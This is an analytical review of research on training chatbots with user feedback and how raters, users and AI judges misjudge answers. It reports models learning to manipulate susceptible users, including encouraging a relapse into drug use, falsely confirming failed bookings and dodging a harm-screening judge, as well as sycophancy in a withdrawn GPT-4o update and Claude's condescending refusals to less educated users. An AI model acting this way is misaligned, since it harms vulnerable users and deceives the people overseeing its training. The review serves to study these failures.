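The faults in the training don't affect the results Wen's study recorded before it. On the reading task, experienced readers misjudged 41 to 43% of the untrained models' answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People with no time limit had established the right answers from the same passages. Lack of time can evidently impair judgment as much as lack of knowledge, and it is easier to fix.

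More time would help less with medical answers, because lay raters like the participants in Shekar's study may be unable to check them however long they have. Experts could replace them, but *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text-generating systems, warns that different groups of experts may disagree.

Agreement between raters is not good evidence that they are right, either. In Wen's programming task, two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, while an evaluator's verdict correlated with the truth at only 0.49. If the evaluators had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two of them would have been about $0.49^2$, or 0.24. The higher figure means they tended to make the same mistakes, probably because they all relied on a few simple tests. Averaging over more evaluators would not remove these shared mistakes.

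These evaluators were not vulnerable in the usual sense. They were paid, healthy enough to work and often well educated, with no personal interest in the answer. Their mistakes are strong evidence that misjudging AI answers is a general human problem, although the studies did not include vulnerable people for comparison.

### Advice to a person the judge doesn't know

When the right answer depends on who is asking, raters need to know about the user as well as the subject. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for advice on health and money. They used Reddit posts to write questions that anyone might ask, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable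 clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

The judge was another language model, OpenAI's o3. It rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, considering how likely harm was, how severe it would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated each answer once for a generic user and once with a client's profile. Without a profile, it rated the answers as safe, at about 5. For clients of low vulnerability, adding the profile left the score unchanged or raised it slightly. For those of medium vulnerability, it made little difference to the score for financial advice but lowered the score for health advice to about 4. For highly vulnerable clients, scores fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for both kinds of advice and all three models.

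A paid rater who reads only the conversation knows as little about the user as the judge without a profile. If these scores are roughly right, such a rater will judge safety accurately or slightly too pessimistically for people with little to lose, and too optimistically for the people whom bad advice would hurt most. The developer then gets an overoptimistic signal about the people most at risk, even if the rater makes no mistake about the subject matter.

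People often mention some of their circumstances when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. They started either with the facts that professionals considered most relevant or with those that ordinary chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about one point below the score from a judge without the profile.

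The results did not differ significantly between the two lists of facts, because the lists were so similar. Professionals and users shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. Encouragingly, lay people seem to have a good idea of which facts about themselves matter. But they were answering a survey question, and people may leave out more when they type a real one, as many of Bean's participants did.

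The exact size of the gap deserves little weight. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against experts, partly because clinicians and financial advisers would need extensive training to agree acceptably on such ratings. The scoring method also makes some gap almost inevitable, because the same mistake is rated as more severe, and the answer scores lower, if it would do more harm to a poor or sick client, even if nobody could have written a better answer. The second experiment is more informative because the models gave safer answers, by the judge's standard, once they knew more about the client.

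Telling a model about the user can also make its answers worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short description of the user, and varied the user's education, command of English and country. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education or imperfect English than with no description. On 1,000 school science questions, the drops were smaller, and for GPT-4 they were not statistically significant.

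Claude also refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. The other two models didn't refuse these users more often than users with no description. Claude could have answered many of the questions it refused, because it answered them correctly for other users.

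Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. That would be a real instance of the worked example, in which a model recognises ten patients and tells them what they want to hear. But the study didn't test this explanation, and stereotypes in the training text could produce the same result. A language model wrote most of the descriptions, and they may be caricatures, which would exaggerate the effect.

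The models in that study are now more than two years old, and the newer ones in Kempermann's study gave better advice when they knew more about a vulnerable user. But the two studies measured different things, and advice can become more cautious without becoming more accurate. In either case, a rater who reads one conversation at a time cannot tell that someone with a better education would have received a better answer. To find that out, a developer has to ask the model the same question on behalf of different users and compare the answers.

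### Errors that users notice and AI judges miss

Users provide facts about themselves, but their complaints also help to correct mistakes that a strong AI judge often overlooks, as Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer or asked for a correction. A model then revised each answer twice, with and without the user's comment. Google's Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

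A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions. When only the revision made with the user's comment had resolved the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the time for Qwen. In the rest of these cases, it called a tie or chose the revision that still had the problem.

To get cases with a known right answer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted 2,000 errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, and had a model write the complaints. When only the revision with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge chose correctly 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen.

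Those two figures probably differ because a judge has trouble with errors that it would have trouble fixing. Gemini 3.1 Pro often found the errors that the small model couldn't fix easy, but it often had trouble with those that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly in 88% of the cases where it could fix the error unaided, but in only 72% of those where it had needed the complaint. The revisions made without a complaint also changed more style and less content, and the judge tended to favour stylistic changes.

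A developer who uses an AI judge to decide whether user feedback is worth having could therefore reject useful feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this happened in an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, in which a reward model scored answers regenerated from scratch higher than those based on users' comments.

A complaint saying only that the answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors the models fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen. Such a complaint carries roughly the same information as a thumbs-down. But the model that planted the error also wrote the complaint, so these complaints were always justified, unlike a thumbs-down from a patient who wanted antibiotics.

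The evidence from real conversations is weaker for a similar reason. An AI decided whether a revision had resolved the problem by checking whether it addressed the user's comment, so giving in to a user who was wrong would have counted as a success. When humans checked 65 of these cases, Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also left out positive feedback, so their results are a good reason to take complaints seriously but don't show that praise is reliable, and praise was the problem with the Swiss patient's feedback.

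Before the test, the researchers had also discarded 52% of the feedback because a model judged that it did not apply to everyone asking the same question. A typical example would be a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Such comments help little in training a model to answer the general question, but they contain information that an outside judge doesn't have.

Some mistakes are visible only to someone who knows both the subject and the user's circumstances, and often neither the user nor an outside rater knows both. For example, a chatbot might fail to warn a patient that a painkiller is dangerous with their blood thinner. A pharmacist rating the conversation would catch the mistake if the patient had mentioned the blood thinner. But a patient who doesn't know that the drugs interact has no particular reason to mention it, so both the patient and the pharmacist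 might reasonably approve of the answer.

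## Experiments that train models on simulated user feedback

The conversations that paid raters judge usually contain no information about the rater, so a model trained on those ratings can only learn what pleases raters on average. A model trained on users' ratings could learn what pleases each kind of user, because users describe themselves and their problems in the conversation. Williams and colleagues tested whether this happens by training chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Running the experiment with real users would have been expensive and, with topics such as addiction, ethically doubtful.

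### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a fresh batch of simulated users, each with a different problem or request.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.
3. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. The rest play no part in training.
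4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the chatbot more likely to give the approved answers and less likely to give the others. The updated chatbot then starts the next round.

The researchers used ratings as a substitute for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because the simulated users were bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. They trained the chatbot until its ratings stopped rising and kept the version that scored highest, as a developer probably would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice.

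| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What raises the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | An ongoing problem, such as addiction, theft or violent anger | Support for the harmful urge | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event; the booking tool always fails, out of the user's sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
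| Advice on an action | A question about trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards trying it |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first set of runs, every simulated user rewarded these answers. Before training, the model had behaved well except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

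The settings involve different kinds of misjudgement. A false booking confirmation could fool anyone, as could the hidden error message in Lang's example. In the therapy setting, the feedback misleads only if the user would rather hear that a harmful urge is fine, and many people wouldn't.

### Targeting 2% of users

Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Susceptible users rewarded answers that validated their harmful urges. The others rewarded answers that were compassionate but set boundaries, according to *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project (Carroll, 2024). Both groups had serious problems, so they differed more in how they rated answers than in how much they had at stake.

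Each conversation began with background notes like those a chatbot with memory might keep from earlier sessions. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Making the group smaller did little to protect it, as the arithmetic of the ten seriously ill users predicts.

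The researchers showed the difference by testing a model trained with 10% susceptible users on two versions of the same man. Pedro, a restaurant owner, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was too tired to work. When the notes about Pedro described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take "a small hit" to get through the week. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his three days without the drug and challenged his belief that he needed it for his job.

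The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though sometimes it also planned to leave out the risks. A developer who searched this reasoning for stated plans to exploit users would usually find claims of helping them. However, the researchers' prompt included repeated demands for the model's motives, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produces its answer.

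### Why standard tests missed it

Developers normally test a model before releasing it, so Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained chatbots. The first measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. The second measures whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it, and the third measures how often it completes a sentence with something toxic. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained only on susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

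The tests probably missed the harmful behaviour because they used the wrong inputs. A quiz question contains nothing to suggest that the user is dependent on the chatbot, so the model answers as it would for most people. The behaviour does not seem to have been too narrow to appear outside the training situations, because it carried over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, the chatbot trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings.

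An AI judge could recognise the harmful answers in the therapy and political settings when it saw conversations like those used in training, but it often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. This check also requires access to the training situations, which outside evaluators seldom have.

### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues first tried to stop the harmful behaviour by mixing two public safety datasets into each round of training. This did little in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. It did improve the chatbot's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

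The second repair was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations selected for training and removed those it considered harmful. The researchers tried a plain question about harm, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried training the chatbot against the vetoed answers instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and using versions together didn't add up their benefits.

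They fell short for two different reasons. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce more of them because it was trained on borderline answers that the judge let through. Perhaps a reply that sympathised with a craving passed the judge and got a better rating than one that firmly advised against a relapse, and repeated training then moved the chatbot further in that direction. If so, removing every harmful example isn't enough, because users' preferences among the acceptable examples can still train the chatbot towards harm.

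In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. In Carroll's example, a user wanted tickets for an international film festival, and the chatbot said that watching subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge failed to recognise the problem, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions said that hiding an error from the user was deception. Carroll compares the process to "whack a mole", because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive for a subtler one.

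The subtler form is also harder to detect from feedback. A traveller with a false confirmation finds out at the hotel, and a rating given after the trip would reflect that, but someone who decided not to go to a festival may never learn that the booking tool was broken.

Better judges might catch more of this. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues tested how well judges can detect a related kind of steering. They gave 15 models a hidden commercial goal, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve models used a customer's distress or shortage of money as an argument for the company's preferred option. AI judges without special training identified such answers with an average accuracy of at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% but did worse on kinds of vulnerability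 that were missing from their training.

These models were following an instruction, so the study is evidence about detection, not about the effects of training on feedback. One of them, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden goal in no more than 2.1% of replies at any level of pressure, so not all newer models behave this way.

### How much the simulation assumes

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' preference for validation into the simulation, so their experiment shows what this kind of training does if some users reward harmful answers and the model can identify those users. It can't show how many real people would reward such answers, or whether people with more at stake are worse judges.

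They reply that a small minority is enough, and that some real users almost certainly give misleading feedback, a few perhaps deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information. The reply is convincing but incomplete, because it includes no estimate of how often the problem occurs.

Another objection is that describing users as gullible makes them too easy to target. The researchers also ran versions of the experiment without that description, in which half of the users were susceptible.

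| What set susceptible users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear differences in how they wrote | The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the description |
| Very slight differences in how they wrote | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble over two turns |
| Nothing in the opening situation | It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |
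| Favourite colour, red instead of blue | It learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the description |

The word "gullible" had apparently made the chatbot slightly more careful, so this objection mostly fails. But these runs don't show that a model can find a 2% minority from weak clues. Suppose a clue picks out 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the rest. If half of all users are susceptible, 79% of those picked out are susceptible, but if only 2% of users are, the figure falls to 7%. A chatbot that encouraged everyone picked out would then displease far more users than it pleased. Targeting a small group therefore requires strong clues, which a long conversation or a memory of earlier conversations could provide.

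The researchers agree that some details were unrealistic, particularly a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that reliably turn out well. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how common it is. The simulated users also rated every conversation, whereas real users rate very few.

All of the chatbots were small by current standards. The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters and were tuned less carefully. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. However, when they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two turns.

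Lacking real users, they cite Wen's study, in which training made human evaluators accept more wrong answers. They argue that users should be easier to fool than evaluators about whom the model knows nothing. That argument is reasonable, but Chandna and colleagues' later criticism of Wen's reading experiment weakened the evidence for it.

### Other models and training methods

The closest replication, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), gives mixed results. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models in three of the four settings, leaving out booking help. Half of the users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than it treated the others.

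Larger models targeted susceptible users less in therapy-style talk (a rank correlation of -0.84 between size and targeting) but more in the other two settings (0.81 for advice on actions and 0.72 for political questions). To find out why, the researchers gradually changed the advice setting to resemble the therapy setting. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The link reversed fully only when the notes also described users' vulnerability openly and the two groups no longer differed in writing style.

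Larger models thus seem to become more cautious when users say openly that they are vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a tone that suggests a user wants approval. If this holds for real products, someone who tells a therapy chatbot about an addiction may be safer than someone who asks a general-purpose assistant, in a hopeful tone, whether smoking is a good way to stay thin.

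Eshuijs and colleagues also found that earlier safety training gave some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harm. This protection failed in the original experiment by Williams and colleagues, possibly because of the training method. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, which mainly reinforces answers the model already produces fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the highest-rated answers from a large batch of conversations, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if its rating was high enough. They had expected manipulation to emerge whatever the method, but these results suggest that the method matters a good deal.

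Tests run before training were of little help in predicting which models would become harmful. Of seven publicly available safety benchmarks, the sycophancy benchmark did best, but it predicted harm strongly only in the advice setting, not in the therapy setting.

The replication does not show whether its results hold for larger, newer models, because it used older families, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, and models with at most 14 billion parameters. Simulated feedback may also depend on which model provides it. When Eshuijs and colleagues had a second language model rate the same answers, its ratings agreed poorly with those of the first.

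Training on approval can increase deception even when the audience isn't especially susceptible. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two models with 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They measured five kinds of undesirable content in each model's output, including misleading product claims and disinformation. Nine of the ten rates rose, and the exception was one model's disinformation on social media, which fell. The increases were often large in relative terms but small in absolute ones. For example, the other model's misleading product claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of its sales pitches.

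El and Zou also had real people choose between product descriptions that one of the models wrote before and after training. People chose the description written after training 56% of the time, so an improvement learned from simulated customers carried over to humans. The test didn't establish whether the misleading claims helped persuade them.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta's experiments with real users produced milder behaviour. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn hearts, its tone became more cheerful, and the biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of messages with that word rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained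 version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

This result is much less alarming than encouraging drug use, but the researchers also trained the chatbot on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They broke the hearts down by topic rather than by type of user, so they could easily have missed harm to a small group.

Nie and colleagues concluded that models that predict thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the reward favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, which reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's problems with sycophancy.

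A bias against clarifying questions could be harmful in medicine, where the participants in Bean's study often left out important symptoms. Simulated users may not reveal this bias. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, simulated users gave higher ratings to advice that included a question, while Han's chatbot learned to end its messages with a follow-up question about half as often. Many of those follow-up questions were probably offers of further help, so the two findings aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to doubt that simulated users share real users' preferences.

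### Personal profiles and the strength of the bias

Chatbots increasingly keep information about their users, which could supply the strong clues that targeting needs. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how such information affects sycophancy in 14 models without any further training. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and counted how often a model endorsed a claim that it should have challenged. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points. An unrelated long text lowered it slightly, so length doesn't explain the increase.

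The same study suggests that real people reward agreement much less consistently than the susceptible users in these simulations. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of votes and the less agreeable one in 20%. In the remaining votes, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was only 1.5 percentage points in a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable, because the user was often right.

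On Chatbot Arena, the gap grew from 8 percentage points when the user's claim had low stakes to 16 when it had high stakes. In an older dataset from Anthropic, in which crowd-workers acted as if they had written the requests, the gap shrank from 13 points to 3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such contrasts partly to the different roles that annotators play. Annotators may find it easier to prefer an unwelcome answer when they are pretending to have the problem, though the two datasets also differ in their topics and models.

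## Thumbs ratings and case reports from deployed chatbots

Experiments with simulated users can't show how often real people approve of answers that harm them, but records published by two AI companies offer some evidence. OpenAI has described an update that it trained partly on thumbs ratings and withdrew within days, and Anthropic has analysed more than half a million ratings of conversations with Claude. Neither company reports how vulnerable users' ratings compared with those of other users.

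### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI later said that this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

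The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

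When developers train on several rewards at once, the model learns to favour answers with the highest weighted total. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 1 point, and three training changes each shift the difference 0.4 points towards the flattering answer. One change cuts the honest answer's lead to 0.6 points and two cut it to 0.2, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. A developer who tested each change alone would see the honest answer stay ahead, which fits OpenAI's statement that each had looked beneficial on its own. In this example, dropping any one change would keep the honest answer ahead, so it would make little sense to call the thumbs reward the sole cause.

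Most of OpenAI's checks before the release gave good results. Its offline tests generally looked fine, although none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a comparison test, the small group of users who tried the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

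The doubts came from staff, including some expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's own post says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some worried more about tone and style. The discussion may have taken place outside the formal tests. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because users liked it, a decision the company has since called wrong.

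This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer choosing which version to release. The evidence that thumbs ratings made the model sycophantic is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", gives no figure for the weight of the thumbs reward, and doesn't describe a version trained without it, which would have been the obvious test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

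However, the version that OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Since OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward with the April update, the earlier flattery must have had another source, such as the choices of paid raters. The thumbs reward probably made an existing tendency worse.

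OpenAI did not pick the users in its comparison test for being vulnerable, so their approval suggests that many people like this kind of answer. Yet many users complained as soon as everyone had the new version. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority whose dislike did not show in the test's averages. Users may also find it hard to recognise flattery from their own conversations alone. Someone whose idea the chatbot calls brilliant has reason to doubt the praise after seeing that it also likes the soggy cereal cafe, but people in a small test would rarely have seen each other's answers.

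In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found the safer model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. After they objected, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available, but set its retirement for 13 February 2026, when about 0.1% of users, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Their loyalty shows strong approval, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for them. Some may have found comfort in it, and others may have been among the people it was harming.

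### Ratings of conversations with Claude

The largest study of how users rate potentially harmful conversations is by Sharma and colleagues (ICML 2026). They measured how common the problems were in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To find out how users felt about them, they used a second sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8% had a thumbs-up.

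A smaller model first screened out purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the remaining conversations and graded each from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would come to hold false beliefs, that they would let Claude decide what was right or wrong, and that they would hand over personal decisions to it. It also looked for signs that the risk had become real. The table compares approval with the 79.8% average.

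| Risk | Severe cases in ordinary conversations | Approval when the risk was moderate or severe | Approval when it had visibly become real |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgments left to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
| Decisions and actions left to Claude | About 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

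The researchers found no case in the ordinary conversations where the second risk had visibly become real, so the low approval in that row may be based on few ratings.

About 1 in 55 conversations had signs of moderate vulnerability, in addition to the roughly 1 in 300 with signs of severe vulnerability, according to a summary by Anthropic. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation carried a moderate or severe risk, and the more often that risk had visibly become real.

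Part of this pattern may come from the method. The same model graded vulnerability and risk from the same conversation, and its definition of moderate vulnerability includes a reduced capacity to make decisions. A user who keeps asking Claude what to do could therefore raise both grades. Topic probably matters too. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People in distress presumably talk more about relationships, lifestyle and health.

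The model's grades are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's grade, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If a person graded a conversation mild and the model graded it moderate, that would count as agreement, even though only the model's grade would flag the conversation as risky.

### Regret and continued belief

The difference between the last two columns separates two kinds of mistake that look identical when the user first rates the response. Users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted had seen the result and could still compare those messages with what they would have said themselves. Others adopted elaborate conspiracy theories and told Claude "you've opened my eyes". Some of them ended relationships or lost money, and most went on believing. They were judging Claude's answers by the beliefs those answers had strengthened, so a later rating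 would catch many of the regretted messages but few of the false beliefs.

However, the contrast comes partly from how the categories were defined. Expressions of regret were among the signs that a delegated action had gone wrong, and people who say they regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Similarly, grateful remarks such as "thank you for saving the day Claude" helped identify users who had adopted a false belief. Someone who sent a drafted message and was happy with it might never appear in the third row, and someone who later gave up a conspiracy theory had little reason to return and say so. The ratings therefore can't show how often people regret such actions or recover from such beliefs, but they are better evidence that a thumbs rating depends on whether the user has noticed a problem.

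*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, argues that people approve of having a false belief confirmed because they prefer information that supports what they already think and reasoning that leads to a comforting conclusion. It also argues that chatbots learn to validate users because validation feels good to the people who score their answers. Everyone has these tendencies, so the explanation doesn't imply that vulnerable users are worse judges, but it does suggest that the same tendencies could do much more damage to someone who already believes their family is spying on them.

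### What Anthropic's reward model preferred

Raw thumbs ratings seem to favour risky answers, but developers usually combine them with other signals or don't train on them at all. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. They had Claude write conversations in which the user's last message invited a bad answer, and kept the 360 that most often produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers checked how the reply with the highest reward model score changed as they included more of the replies.

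Giving the reward model more replies to choose from had little effect on the share of risky answers it chose. Anthropic's training for honesty and harmlessness may therefore have offset some of the preference for such answers in raw ratings. But training a chatbot on this reward model would do little to make risky answers less common. The test would have shown a reduction if there had been one, because the share fell as the number of replies grew when the researchers used an ideal judge that always avoided risky answers.

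Some of the answers counted as risky may have been the better ones. In one example, a divorcing father says that his eight-year-old daughter is crying in her room after a fight over homework, and asks Claude to just tell him what to do. The reply counted as risky told him to sit with her, forget the worksheet for the night and look for a therapist for both of them. The other gave fairly similar advice, but added that he knew his daughter better than Claude did and asked what felt truer to him. The reward model scored the first reply 1.85 and the second 1.23. It is not at all clear that the second would have been better for an exhausted parent.

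The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes graded identical advice differently depending on whether it included a phrase like "you know best". If the grading of real conversations had a similar flaw, part of the extra approval for delegated decisions may reflect real help. This is a much weaker defence of the ratings in the first row of the table, since few people would argue that confirming a delusion is good for the user.

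### What the ratings leave open

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked the conversation they had, but the study has no comparison answers to show how they would have rated a more careful one. People who spend a hundred messages developing a theory with Claude presumably enjoy it, and they might have rated a gentle challenge almost as highly. The pattern was at least similar across topics, so it doesn't arise merely because users give a thumbs-down to code that fails.

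Sharma and colleagues report approval by type of risk but not by the user's vulnerability. They find that vulnerable users have riskier conversations and that risky conversations get more approval, but this doesn't show that vulnerable users approve of risky answers more than other people do. Suppose half of the flagged conversations came from vulnerable users, who approved of 78% of them, and other users approved of 92% of theirs. Overall approval would be 85%, which is above average, even though vulnerable users had approved less than average. Swapping the two percentages would give the same overall rate.

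Anthropic could probably settle this with data it already has, because the researchers also graded the rated conversations for vulnerability. The most useful analysis would compare the gap in approval between flagged and unflagged conversations among vulnerable users with the same gap among everyone else. A larger gap among vulnerable users would be the first direct evidence from a real product that the people with the most at stake are also the worst at judging whether they were helped.

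Trends over time are similarly hard to interpret. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of ratings that were positive rose from 75.7% to 83.7%, while risky conversations became more common among those that users rated. Risky conversations stayed below 10% of the total, so they could explain at most two or three of those eight percentage points, and better models probably explain much of the rest. But a developer who measured progress only by approval would have seen improvement and missed the rise in risky conversations.

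The researchers also found that in conversations about mental health, risk was higher in the months when the topic was more popular, with a correlation of 0.92. This doesn't show that users seek out riskier answers, because both figures rose during the year, and any two rising series will be correlated. In conversations about software, where popularity was falling, the correlation was -0.92.

### Who gives ratings, and when

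Theory did not settle whether the users most at risk give more or fewer ratings than others, but Sharma's two samples suggest they may give more. By November 2025, users showed moderate vulnerability in about 4% of rated interactions, compared with just under 2% of ordinary conversations a month later. The gap was proportionally wider for users who had visibly adopted false beliefs. They appeared in about 1% of rated interactions at the peak in August 2025, but in only 0.048% of ordinary conversations that December.

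Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates between the samples, because people who choose to rate are not typical users. That difference matters here because these users don't seem to have stopped giving ratings, and may have supplied more than their share. One simple explanation could be their very long conversations, which offer more chances to rate. The samples also differ in months and models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

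Strong feelings probably play a part as well. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements (2025)*, a paper on ordinary software, describes how satisfied or dissatisfied users click on feedback buttons more often than users with neutral opinions. Users who believe that a chatbot has revealed a hidden truth are unlikely to feel neutral about it, so they are probably more likely to rate it.

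The timing of thumbs ratings favours pleasant conversations too. Meta's users often gave a thumbs-up when saying goodbye. A rating given then can't reflect the outcome of any advice, because the user hasn't acted on it yet.

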